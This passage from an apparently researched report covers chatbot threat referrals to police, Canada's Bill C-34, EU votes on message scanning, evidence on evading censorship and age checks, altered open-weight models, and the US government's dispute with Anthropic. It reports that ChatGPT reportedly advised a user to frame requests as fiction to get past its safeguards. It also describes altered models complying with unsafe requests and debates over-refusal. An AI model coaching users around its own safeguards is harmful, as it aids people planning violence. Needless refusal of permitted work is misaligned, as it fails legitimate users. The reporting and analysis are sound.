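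Two cases show what can follow a referral:

- In Florida, a 25-year-old man told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese summary of a USA Today report, says OpenAI told the FBI and the police arrested him in May. He had also been harassing the woman directly. He pleaded guilty to three charges in August and received eight years' probation.
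- In Brazil, police arrested a farmer whom they accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack officers. He spent 54 days in custody before his release with an electronic bracelet. His lawyer says he is innocent.

The Florida case is a good argument for referrals, since the woman was in real danger. The Brazilian case is harder to judge before a trial. In both, the records that reached investigators reportedly contained the man's messages but not ChatGPT's replies. Leaving out the replies might be an attempt to disclose as little as possible, but it also fits Marple's suspicion, because the replies would show whether ChatGPT had encouraged the user. The replies could also help a defendant, for example by showing that a conversation was fiction.

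The dispute over the Tumbler Ridge records raises the same problem. British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September, and the province's attorney general said the company had refused to share the attacker's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had described how well a shotgun would work in a classroom and suggested presenting requests as fiction to get around its safeguards. If that is right, the failure involved ChatGPT's answers as well as the information OpenAI kept from the police.

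According to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI announced in late October that ChatGPT would give everyone less detail about past mass attacks, even if the details were public, and could end a conversation with someone who kept returning to violence. A reporter or historian may reasonably call the limit on public facts over-refusal. OpenAI also promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027.

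Police also request data themselves. OpenAI received 75 government requests for the content of conversations in the second half of 2025, and OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 146 for the first half of 2026. In those later six months, the company also filed 126,597 reports about child sexual exploitation, which US law requires once a company knows of such material. Those reports far outnumber the referrals for violence, yet they have caused much less public anger. People seem to accept reporting more readily when the material is illegal than when an employee has to guess what someone will do next.

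### Canada's bill

The Logic, a business publication, reported that a federal panel considered whether to make reporting mandatory. It also asked its subscribers what a new online harms law should address. Of those who answered, 72% chose a duty on chatbot companies to report threats, and 57% chose a social media ban for teenagers. These subscribers are not typical Canadians, but few who answered can have seen the issue only as one of privacy. Less than 1% said they "greatly" trusted technology companies with their personal information.

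The government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, in June 2026 without a duty to notify the police. In *Everything All At Once*, Geist (2026) explains that the bill follows the transparency approach he had recommended. Companies would have to publish their criteria for notifying the police, "if any", and the number of notifications. A review after five years would consider whether to make notification compulsory. If a user expressed an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, a chatbot would have to interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service with human staff.

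Critics on the right still see the bill as surveillance. One is Luke Neilson, vice president of the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a Canadian legal advocacy group. In The Epoch Times, a conservative newspaper, he argues that a company can't interrupt dangerous conversations without examining all the harmless ones. Because companies can be fined up to 3% of worldwide revenue for breaking the law, he expects them to report too much to the police, and he expects users to avoid subjects such as terrorism or mental illness.

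A chatbot has to process every message to answer it, so his point about examining every conversation is weaker than it sounds. It could send someone to a crisis line without storing the message or showing it to an employee. His worry about excessive reporting is more persuasive. The Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act* says a new regulator would issue guidelines on when companies should notify the federal police. Companies might follow the guidelines closely even if they weren't formally required to, because the same regulator could fine them for breaking other parts of the law.

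The bill was still in committee in early December 2026. According to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026), members will consider amendments in the new year, and the governing Liberals have the majority to decide which ones pass. The main disputes have been about age checks for social media and the definition of hate, which the Conservatives want to narrow. Parliament has therefore paid more attention to the charge of censorship than to the charge that the bill would encourage companies to watch chatbot users.

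### Europe's permission to scan messages

The European dispute is about messages between people rather than conversations with a chatbot. EU privacy rules protect the confidentiality of messages, so companies such as Meta and Microsoft need an exemption to scan them for child sexual abuse. The EU granted a temporary exemption in 2021 while it negotiated a permanent law, and in 2024 it extended the exemption until 3 April 2026. Opponents call the temporary law "Chat Control 1.0" and the permanent proposal "Chat Control 2.0".

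On 11 March 2026, the European Parliament voted 458 to 103 to extend the exemption that lets companies scan private messages for child sexual abuse material, but with strict limits. According to the Parliament's *Child sexual abuse online*, the exemption would last only until August 2027, exclude encrypted messages, and cover only known abuse images or material that someone had flagged. Companies could scan only the messages of people whom a judicial authority reasonably suspected.

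Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, failed to reach an agreement. On 26 March Parliament therefore voted on the European Commission's broader and longer extension, and rejected it by 311 votes to 228, with 92 abstentions. The European Parliament's second press release titled *Child sexual abuse online* (2026) confirmed that the exemption would expire. Most members had supported a narrower version two weeks earlier, so the rejection was probably as much about the scope of the scanning as about whether to allow it at all.

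Dreyer (2026), in *EU Extends Voluntary Chat Control*, says that most platforms kept scanning after the lapse, without a clear legal basis and at the risk of being held liable. They may have judged that breaking privacy law was less risky than missing evidence of child abuse. Most users would have noticed no difference, because scanning is nearly invisible unless a false match sends someone's private picture to a reporting agency.

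Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola, then suggested that the governments return to the text Parliament had rejected, according to *The “Chat Control 1.0” saga* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups that campaigned against the law. The governments agreed, which sent the text to a second reading. At that stage, a text passes automatically unless an absolute majority of Parliament's members, 360 votes, rejects or amends it, so absences help it pass. The centre-right European People's Party used an urgency procedure to skip the committee stage and hold the vote in July, at the last session before the summer break, when more than 100 members were absent.

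| Proposal in the July vote | For | Against | Result with 360 needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject the extension | 314 | 276 | Failed |
| Scan only specific suspects | 322 | 255 | Failed |
| Ban scanning for unknown abuse images | 345 | 237 | Failed |
| Ban scanning for attempts to groom children | 346 | 254 | Failed |

Two other amendments did reach 360 votes. They exclude end-to-end encrypted messages from scanning, including scanning on the user's device before encryption, a method similar to the one Apple had planned for photos. The Commission and the governments accepted the exclusion, and the exemption applies again from 31 July 2026 until 3 April 2028.

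Dreyer considers the procedure formally lawful but unusual, and says the rush prevented hearings and a proper assessment of the effect on fundamental rights. EDRi is right that a simple majority of those voting wanted to reject the text. But some absent members might have supported the text, so the vote doesn't show that a majority of the whole Parliament opposed it.

### A victim, a narrower scope or procedure?

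Voting rules best explain why scanning returned in Europe. Opposition had not shrunk, with 311 votes in March and 314 in July. Opponents won in March because the extension needed a majority to pass, but by July they needed 360 votes to stop it. Supporters gained 48 votes, perhaps because some had second thoughts about the lapse, but they would still have lost under the March rules.

The narrower scope probably helped the law less than it seems. Companies generally can't read end-to-end encrypted messages, so exempting them ended little existing scanning, and Parliament wanted much tighter limits. Apple had also proposed a narrow search, for known images only and with a high threshold, but its critics still objected because they expected the list of images to grow.

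Identifiable victims mattered most to the survival of OpenAI's monitoring. Before Tumbler Ridge, critics could point to the users whose privacy OpenAI was invading, while the people its monitoring might save were hypothetical. Afterwards, eight people were dead and there was a record that employees had discussed calling the police. Harm from monitoring, such as a frightened user or a pointless police visit, seldom becomes public in the same way, so it is easier for a company to defend an unnecessary report than a failure to make a necessary one.

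But the existence of victims isn't enough to bring monitoring back, since child abuse was just as serious when Apple dropped its scanner and when Parliament let the exemption lapse. It also mattered whether the monitoring already existed. European platforms and OpenAI were already running their systems, and stopping would have meant accepting responsibility for whatever they then missed. Apple would have had to introduce scanning on devices its customers owned. Europe's scanning will need another vote before April 2028 unless the permanent law is ready by then. The members who failed to stop it in July could block it again if it returns to a first reading.

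## How many people go around features they see as censorship?

Most people put up with a restriction or use something else. Evasion becomes common mainly when a restriction suddenly takes away something people use every day, and then about half of them may find a way round it. Researchers have counted AI models altered to refuse less, but not the people who use them. The best evidence on how many people evade restrictions therefore comes from state censorship, bans on online communities and age checks.

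### Two studies of China's firewall

China blocks many foreign websites with a system called the Great Firewall. People can get past it with a virtual private network (VPN), which routes their traffic through a computer elsewhere, but few normally do. *The Impact of Media Censorship* (Chen and Yang, 2018) cites an estimate that about 3% of Chinese internet users regularly buy such tools.

On 29 September 2014, three days after large protests began in Hong Kong, the Chinese government suddenly blocked Instagram in mainland China. The political scientists William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts measured the effect using posts tagged with a location there. In their sample, the number of people posting each day fell from 6,368 to 3,376, or 53% of the earlier number. Those still posting now needed a VPN or a similar tool. One VPN app rose overnight from 1,229th to sixth place among iPhone downloads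 in China.

Hobbs and Roberts estimated very roughly that 8 to 16 million people kept using Instagram. People who tag their location may be keener on Instagram than other users, so the true share who stayed could be less than half.

The same tools also gave people access to other blocked sites. The number of new Twitter accounts from mainland China jumped by more than 600% that day. There was no similar jump in Hong Kong, which is outside the firewall, so the protests alone can't explain the increase. Almost 80% of the accounts these new users first followed belonged to entertainers, artists or athletes, but views of blocked Wikipedia pages also rose, including pages about the 1989 crackdown in Tiananmen Square.

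Hobbs and Roberts call this a gateway effect. It differs from reactance and from the "Streisand effect", in which an attempt to hide something makes more people want to see it. Fewer people used Instagram after the block, and those who stayed were trying to keep a habit rather than defy the government.

Chen and Yang found much less demand for banned material. In late 2015 they recruited about 1,800 students at two Beijing universities and set aside the 331 who already used a tool to get past the firewall. They gave a random two thirds of the others free access to the uncensored internet for 18 months. For four months, they also encouraged a separately chosen random two thirds to read foreign news, first with newsletters and then with quizzes that offered small payments.

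Among students who received access to the uncensored internet without encouragement, only 55% activated it, despite repeated reminders. By comparison, 86% of students offered a free account on a Chinese video site activated it within a week. Students who actively used the uncensored internet spent about 79 minutes a day on foreign websites, roughly half of it on Google, YouTube, Facebook and Twitter. Fewer than 5% of them regularly read foreign news.

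Encouragement had a lasting effect. Students who had activated their access spent an average of 5.6 minutes a week on the Chinese edition of the *New York Times* once the paid quizzes began, and they kept reading after the payments stopped. About 23% of the encouraged students later paid to keep their access. Students newly exposed to this material also reported 21.3% less trust in China's government, according to the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions' *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*

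Chen and Yang conclude that students had underestimated what foreign news was worth to them. Fear of punishment is a less likely reason for their reluctance, since small payments overcame it. "We have to carefully think about the demand for information too," Yang told the American Economic Association.

The two results are consistent because the people studied were in different situations. Instagram's users had lost something they enjoyed every day, while most of the students gained access to news they had never missed. The Open Technology Fund, which supports tools against internet censorship, notes that Instagram's users could have got a VPN earlier but did so only after the block.

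Even if only 5% of eight million people went on to read banned material, that would be 400,000 new readers. A crisis can also lead people to evade censorship and read about sensitive topics, as *COVID-19 Increased Censorship Circumvention and Access to Sensitive Topics in China* (Chang, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) found during the pandemic.

Hobbs and Roberts expect gateway effects to be strongest when a block is sudden, the lost service is hard to replace, and nobody punishes evasion. A new chatbot filter can be sudden and evading it can go unpunished, but the chatbot is rarely hard to replace because there are many others. Unhappy users are therefore more likely to switch products, as some AI Dungeon players did, than to defeat the filter.

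### Communities that moved after a ban

When a platform bans a whole community, its members can rebuild it elsewhere. Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2020), in *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, studied two communities that left the discussion site Reddit for their own websites. One was r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, where Reddit stopped most members from posting in February 2020. The other was r/Incels, a forum for men who blame women or society for their lack of a partner, which Reddit banned in November 2017. The researchers collected posts from the 120 days before and after each move.

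| | People who posted | Posts and comments | Average per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| r/The_Donald on Reddit | 80,002 | 2.95 million | 37 |
| Its own website | 38,510 | 2.67 million | 69 |
| r/Incels on Reddit | 18,088 | 358,000 | 20 |
| Its own website | 2,270 | 411,000 | 181 |

The Trump forum lost about half of its active members and the incel forum lost seven eighths. Both also attracted fewer newcomers. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues emphasise that daily posting dropped when the forums moved, by 55% of its earlier average at the Trump forum and 73% at the incel forum. But posting then recovered, and over the full 120 days the Trump forum's total was only about 10% lower than before, while the incel forum's was about 15% higher. The bans therefore reduced the number of people in these communities much more than the amount they wrote.

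The average per person was higher mostly because the casual members stayed behind. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found 8,651 people who used the same name on Reddit and on the new Trump site. These people had been unusually active on Reddit, but a typical one posted only a little over half as much after moving.

The tone also changed at one of the two sites. The researchers used Google software to score posts that mentioned each group's favourite targets, such as "leftists" or "feminism". At the Trump forum, the share rated as severely toxic rose by 0.9 percentage points, or about 42%. Posts by the people matched by name became more toxic too, so the change didn't come only from milder members leaving. Toxicity didn't change significantly at the incel forum.

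Horta Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that toxicity rose because Reddit was no longer moderating the forum. Anger at the ban could also explain it, and the study can't separate the two explanations. The researchers also followed each group to only one new site, so they missed people who went elsewhere, including to another incel forum on Reddit.

### Age checks in Britain and the United States

Since 25 July 2025, the UK's Online Safety Act has required many services to check users' ages before showing pornography and some other material considered harmful to children. Critics predicted that people would use VPNs to appear to be in another country, and at first many did. BMG Research's *Children’s circumvention behaviours online* (2026), a survey for the British government, cites an estimate by the regulator Ofcom that daily users of VPN apps doubled to around 1.5 million. By November the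 number had fallen to 900,000.

If the number doubled, it started at around 750,000, so about four fifths of the increase had disappeared within four months. The remaining increase of about 150,000 may be lasting. These are estimates from Apptopia, a commercial data firm, according to Ofcom's *Monitoring of VPN usage under the Online Safety Act*.

VPN downloads also stayed above their old level. Compare the Cloud's *UK age verification law drove VPN downloads above 800,000 a month* cites figures from Cybernews, a VPN review website, showing that UK downloads passed two million in August 2025 and were still close to 800,000 in April 2026. Downloads can stay high while daily users fall because many people download an app, use it a few times and stop.

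Far more people seem to have accepted the checks. Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* counted more than 69 million completed checks at 32 services between July and December 2025, though one person could complete several. The Independent reported that Pornhub's unique visitors fell by 31% in one month. Some of the missing visitors probably gave up or went to other sites, but others may have used a VPN and no longer been counted as British.

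Ofcom's VPN figures don't show whether the new users were children or adults. BMG Research helps with this, because in May 2026 it surveyed 2,299 children aged 11 to 17:

- 26% had used a VPN at some time. Their most common reason was to keep their activity private (30% of users), followed by reaching particular websites, apps or games (27%) and watching videos from other countries (25%).
- 22% of VPN users said they used one to reach age-restricted sites, apps or games. BMG Research puts this at 7% of all children, though 22% of 26% is closer to 6%.
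- 39% of all children had got round an age check at least once. Most of these cases involved simple checks that rely on users to state their own age.
- 53% had deliberately chosen a website, app or game because it had no age check or one that looked easy to get around.

Children were much more likely to choose a different service than to use a VPN to reach restricted material. Parents paid for 43% of the children's VPNs, which makes it hard to treat VPN use in general as defiance. More than half of the users had started within the past year, perhaps because of the law or because they were getting older. Children may under-report or exaggerate what they do.

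According to *The UK drops its VPN restrictions plan* (Stan, 2026), the UK government had considered restricting VPNs but dropped the idea in July 2026, after this research. It told platforms to deal with evasion instead.

Ofcom's *Use of Age Assurance Report 2026* (2026) says that pornography sites without the required age checks are gaining users, and that no single method of checking age eliminates the risk of evasion. Even so, Biometric Update's *Social media companies have failed to enforce their minimum age requirements* reports Ofcom's finding that the checks are an effective deterrent and that only 8% of children online try to reach pornography.

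Evidence from the United States is similar. Louisiana began requiring age checks on pornography sites in January 2023, and many other states have since done the same. A 2025 study by David Lang and colleagues used Google search data to compare states with such laws to similar states without them. Searches for the largest site that complied fell by about half, searches for a large rival that did not comply rose by about 48%, and searches for VPNs rose by about 24%.

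The percentages have different starting points and measure searches rather than visits, so they don't show how many people chose each route. The study also covered only the first months after each law, which is when VPN use was highest in Britain as well. A longer study might find that VPN use faded while the move to sites without checks continued, since users who have found another site have little reason to return.

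### Models altered to refuse less

For AI, the closest equivalent to a site without checks is an open-weight model that someone has altered to refuse less. Anyone can change an open-weight model's parameters to weaken the refusals it learned in training, and then publish the result.

In *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), Bahrad Sokhansanj analysed 8,608 repositories (online download folders) of AI models altered to remove safety features. He tested 20 of these models with unsafe requests, and they complied 80% of the time on average, compared with about 19% for unaltered models. More than half of the repositories used a file format suited to home computers. The top 5% of publishers accounted for over 60% of downloads.

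Repository and download counts don't measure the number of users. The same altered model can appear in several repositories in different formats, and one person may download many models and keep none. A business could download a model once and offer it to thousands of customers.

Mainstream chatbots have a much larger audience than altered models. In the UK, eight in ten children and two thirds of adults use AI chatbots, according to Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026). If each of the 8,608 repositories had 1,000 regular users and nobody used two, the total would be 8.6 million, or about 1% of the 800 million people who used ChatGPT every week in late 2025. The figure of 1,000 is only an illustration, but it would have to be many times higher for altered models to rival the main chatbots.

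A small share could still matter a great deal for safety, because a few hundred people who want help with a serious crime could do harm even if nearly everyone else uses a model that refuses. The share matters more to a company deciding whether its refusals drive customers away. That company should also count people who switch to a more permissive commercial chatbot, but nobody seems to have measured how many do so because of refusals.

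Publishers give mixed reasons for altering models. In a 2023 essay, Eric Hartford, a developer who released several early altered models, objected that popular models reflected the politics and culture of the Americans who made them, and argued that every political and religious group should have a model that suited it. He also complained that refusals got in the way of legitimate work, such as writing a novel with cruel characters, and said that software on his own computer should do what he told it. People who downloaded altered models may have had different reasons.

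### Which motives matter most?

People appear to go around these features most often to keep or gain access to something they enjoy. That was why the Instagram users did it, and it explains much of the students' browsing. Sexual content is an important example. Age checks on pornography produced the clearest rises in VPN use in Western countries, and the loss of erotic roleplay drove much of the protest over Replika.

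Privacy is harder to separate from the wish for access. An adult who uses a VPN to avoid showing identity documents to a pornography site wants both access and privacy. Privacy was the most common reason for using a VPN among British children, but that includes use unrelated to age checks. Someone who runs an AI model on their own computer may also want to keep a company's reviewers from reading their conversations, whether or not they expect refusals.

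Irritation at false refusals is probably a stronger motive for getting around AI safety features than for getting around the older restrictions. An age check blocks an adult only until they pass it, but an oversensitive filter can repeatedly block a novelist's harmless scene.

Political objection was most visible at the Trump forum, whose members had discussed leaving Reddit for years and saw themselves as a political movement. Even there, about half of the active members did not appear on the new site after the ban, which many of them must have seen as political.

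No study seems to have isolated the effect of suspecting a political motive on evasion. Chen and Yang randomly assigned access and encouragement, but not what students believed about the censor. Hobbs and Roberts compared behaviour before and after a block, and BMG Research asked children for their reasons but didn't test those reasons. The missing experiment on "safety" and "censorship" labels could also fill this gap if researchers recorded who left or got around the feature.

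Chen and Yang's experiment suggests that a political motive alone is not enough to make people evade censorship. China's censorship is openly political, and students at elite universities presumably knew that. Yet nearly half of those who received free access to the uncensored internet without encouragement to use it never activated it.

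## What happens when a government makes the charge as a customer?

Users who dislike a safety feature can complain, leave or find a way round it. A government that buys AI has a stronger option: it can write its objection into the contract. President Donald Trump did this in July 2025, when he ordered federal agencies not to buy "woke" AI. The Pentagon went further in early 2026, when it demanded that Anthropic drop two restrictions on how the military could use Claude. Trump's order led mostly to paperwork. Anthropic kept its restrictions, lost the Pentagon as a customer and is still fighting the penalties in court.

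### How buying power turns a complaint into a rule

The US government would need a law to forbid a kind of AI output for everyone, and a law aimed at opinions would probably fail strict scrutiny. As a customer, it needs only a contract. An agency can decide what it wants from a chatbot, as it can for a printer, and turn down any product that doesn't fit. The vendor can refuse to meet those requirements, but it loses the sale.

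The effect can spread to people who never deal with the government. Training a large model is expensive, so a company may change the model it sells to everyone instead of keeping a separate federal version. EFF raised this objection to Trump's order in August 2025, arguing that features or biases added to win government contracts often reach ordinary users. A separate version is cheap if a new system prompt satisfies the government, but not if the change requires different training.

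The First Amendment limits how the government can use this power. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), a rubbish haulier said that a Kansas county had ended his contract because he criticised its board. The Supreme Court held that the Constitution protects contractors from such retaliation. A government can therefore reject a product for what it does, but generally can't punish the seller for its opinions. With AI, the product's behaviour and the seller's opinions are hard to separate, because a company's opinions about safety shape what its product will do.

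### The order against "woke AI"

Trump signed the order on 23 July 2025. The Executive Office of the President's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* (2025) allows agencies to buy only large language models that follow two principles:

- Truth-seeking: a model should answer factual questions truthfully, put historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and admit uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory.
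- Ideological neutrality: a model should be nonpartisan and should not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion. Developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them.

The exception at the end makes the neutrality rule much weaker than it sounds, because a company can keep any slant it discloses, for example by publishing the model's system prompt. The rule also covers only intentional slant, and audits of chatbots have rarely been able to show intent.

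The order gives three examples. One model changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's Founding Fathers in pictures. Another refused requests to celebrate the achievements of white people but fulfilled them for other races. A third generated the answer that a user should not "misgender" someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. The first model was evidently Google's Gemini. Google had stopped it from drawing people within weeks and relaunched the feature 11 months before Trump signed the order. The complaint about Gemini had therefore already succeeded without a government rule.

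Under the order, if a vendor breaks the terms and doesn't fix the problem in a reasonable time, the agency can cancel the contract and charge the vendor the cost of removing the model.

### From a demand to a set of documents

Trump gave the White House budget office 120 days to write instructions for agencies. Its director, Russell Vought, issued them three weeks late, on 11 December 2025, the same day that Trump signed an order against state AI laws. The memo, known as M-26-04, is *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). Agencies that want to buy a language model must ask the vendor for four things:

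- its acceptable use policy, which separates permitted uses from forbidden ones;
- a model, system or data card, which summarises how the developer trained the model, what risks it found and how the model scored in tests;
- tutorials, guides or similar help for users;
- a way for users to report answers that break the two principles.

The large AI companies already publish most of this. For instance, Anthropic's safety document for Claude Fable 5 would easily count as a system card.

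An agency can ask for more if it thinks the planned use calls for it. It can request system prompts, a description of what the safety filters block, and the results of bias tests, such as those using pairs of prompts from opposite political sides. It can also ask whether the vendor changed the model to comply with another country's rules. But the memo sets no pass mark for any test and doesn't define a partisan judgement. It says agencies should avoid demanding model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) "where practicable", which discourages such demands but doesn't ban them.

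Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. They must include the principles in new contracts. Where they can, they should also add the principles to existing contracts before extending them. The memo expires after two years unless the budget office renews it.

Vought also quotes the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI". The order still contains those words, but agencies work from Vought's version, which no longer singles out one side's ideas.

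Vought tells agencies to describe the requirements as "material" to payment, so that they can end a contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. Under the False Claims Act, a US law against defrauding the government, a company that knowingly lies about something material to a payment can also owe three times the government's loss. A vendor that misdescribes its filters could therefore be in more trouble than one that admits to a slant.

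Supporters of the order can cite real failures and the studies that found a left-leaning slant in models' answers. A chatbot that helps people claim benefits or summarises research for officials shouldn't promote anyone's ideology. The order says the government should be "hesitant to regulate" AI in the private marketplace. Disclosure is also a much lighter demand than a list of approved answers.

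Critics reply that a president shouldn't decide which ideas count as ideology. The order's definition of DEI includes concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism, which researchers study and debate. A model that accurately summarised this research would satisfy the first principle but might seem to break the second. A cautious vendor could train its model to avoid the subject, so an order against slanted answers might produce more refusals.

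The memo makes that outcome less likely, because an agency can comply by collecting documents without judging individual answers. The critics would have more reason to worry if agencies began cancelling contracts over particular answers, or if companies changed what their models told the general public about race and sex to suit federal buyers.

### An institute that stopped saying "safety"

The Trump administration had already made the charge against part of the government. The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute in 2023 to study and test advanced models. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the secretary of commerce, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and said that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security".

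The institute was an odd target for that complaint because it tested models by agreement with their developers and had no power to block a model or change its answers.

Much of the testing continued under the new name. Lutnick kept the centre as the companies' main contact for voluntary tests and told it to look for risks involving cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic described how the centre's researchers had attacked their safeguards to find weaknesses. The centre also tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, measuring how easily people could get round their refusals and how often the models repeated the Chinese government's claims. It presented this work on safety features as a matter of security and competition with China.

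### Two uses that Anthropic would not allow

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, was about usage restrictions, not slanted answers. The budget office's memo played little part because the memo's requirements don't apply to national security systems.

Claude was already helping the military with intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. Anthropic's contract allowed most uses but forbade two, which its chief executive defended in the *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026):

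- Mass surveillance of Americans. The government can already buy detailed records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant. Amodei argued that AI could combine these scattered records into a picture of anyone's life, and that the law had not caught up.
- Fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets with no human involved. Amodei accepted that such weapons might one day be necessary for defence, but thought current AI was too unreliable to control them.

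The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". It said it did not intend to use AI in either of the ways Anthropic had forbidden, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use* (2026). It objected to letting a supplier decide which uses were allowed. In Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), a senior official said it was often unclear what would count as mass surveillance or an autonomous weapon. The official said the Pentagon couldn't negotiate each use separately or risk having Claude unexpectedly block one.

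Both sides had a reasonable case. Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but neither can remove Anthropic's managers. A military that has to ask a supplier about borderline cases could also lose time when it matters. But "lawful" is a weak limit when the law predates the technology. Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) notes that existing surveillance law doesn't account for AI. Anthropic also didn't claim a veto over operations. Amodei wrote that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation.

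Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes its dates for the dispute from a later court opinion. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Amodei and gave Anthropic three days to agree. The Pentagon also threatened to declare the company a supply chain risk, or to use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to force it to remove the restrictions. Amodei refused on 26 February, pointing out that one threat treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential.

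Trump responded the next day by calling Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and telling every federal agency to stop using its products, with six months to phase them out. He wrote that the company's "Leftwing nut jobs" were trying to make the military obey "their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution", according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026).

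"Woke" is a poor description of the two restrictions. Anthropic's reason for the limit on weapons was technical, and the company said it would work with the Pentagon to make the systems more reliable. The limit on surveillance does express a political value, but it has support in both parties, and members of Congress from each have opposed the government's purchases of Americans' data. The charge of censorship doesn't fit either, because neither restriction suppressed anyone's speech. Still, critics of chatbots make the same accusation that a safety feature has a political motive.

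OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon hours after Trump's ban. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had just said he shared Anthropic's red lines. OpenAI's contract accepted "all lawful purposes" and set limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons that relied heavily on existing law and Pentagon policy. Limits based on existing law were easier for the Pentagon to accept because they leave the government in control if the law changes. After criticism, OpenAI negotiated clearer wording against the surveillance of Americans.

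### Two laws, two courts, opposite results

Losing a contract worth up to $200 million was a much smaller threat to Anthropic than the supply chain designation. Amodei said the government had reserved that label for US adversaries and had never used it on an American company. Hegseth also announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. According to *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* (McNamee), Anthropic replied that he had no authority to impose a ban that broad.

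Hegseth used two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

| | San Francisco | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided | District Judge Rita Lin | A panel of three appeals judges |
| First ruling | Blocked the measures in March 2026 | Declined to halt the other designation |
| Main ruling | Struck the designation down on 27 August | Upheld the designation on 25 September, 2–1 |
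| Was it retaliation for Anthropic's views? | Yes | No |
| Next step | The government was expected to appeal | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October |

Lin relied mainly on evidence of the government's motives. The government technology site MeriTalk reported that the government had complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Days before calling the company a security risk, Hegseth had proposed forcing it to supply its technology. Officials also kept discussing possible work with Anthropic's newer Mythos model. Lin concluded that the government wanted to "make a public example out of Anthropic" and did not really fear sabotage. Her conclusion is supported by earlier Axios reporting, in which a source said senior defence officials had welcomed the chance to pick a public fight.

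Her ruling also stopped eight other agencies, including the Treasury and the State Department, from carrying out orders to drop Anthropic's products. But it left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by lawful means. This is close to the distinction in *Umbehr*, under which the government can switch contractors but can't punish one for criticising it.

The Washington court considered a 2018 law on federal supply chain security. Its majority held that the Pentagon had good enough reasons to think Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute made it unreliable, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations, Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026)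 reported.

Lin found that Anthropic had no secret access to models once they were in national security systems, so the company couldn't switch Claude off. But a refusal learned in training remains in the model wherever it runs, so Claude could still misread an order and decline to help. Every other supplier's model could do the same, and Lin called Claude "no riskier" than any other model whose inner workings no one can fully inspect. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* reports that government lawyers argued this opacity was itself the problem, because the Pentagon can't check a model as it would a piece of hardware.

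Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought the 2018 law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". Her point matters for other safety features because, if an openly stated limit can make its maker a security risk, a company that writes its restrictions into the contract may be worse off than one that leaves them vague. CCIA, a technology trade association, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors less certain of what counts as a risk.

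Supporters of the ruling see it as common sense. *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'* (Eastman, 2026), a commentary on a conservative legal blog, takes the main point to be that the Pentagon need not depend on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations. That point justifies buying a different model, but it is a weaker argument for the designation, which Anthropic says has cost it billions of dollars in business.

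In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic argued that the decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motives (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 20 November, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

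### The Pentagon moves to other models

The Pentagon did not wait for the courts, but it took months to remove Claude. The model was part of Maven, a system from the data company Palantir that helps the military sort intelligence and choose targets. US forces used it in operations against Iran even after Trump announced the ban. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported in mid-March that it would take more than a month just to begin the switch.

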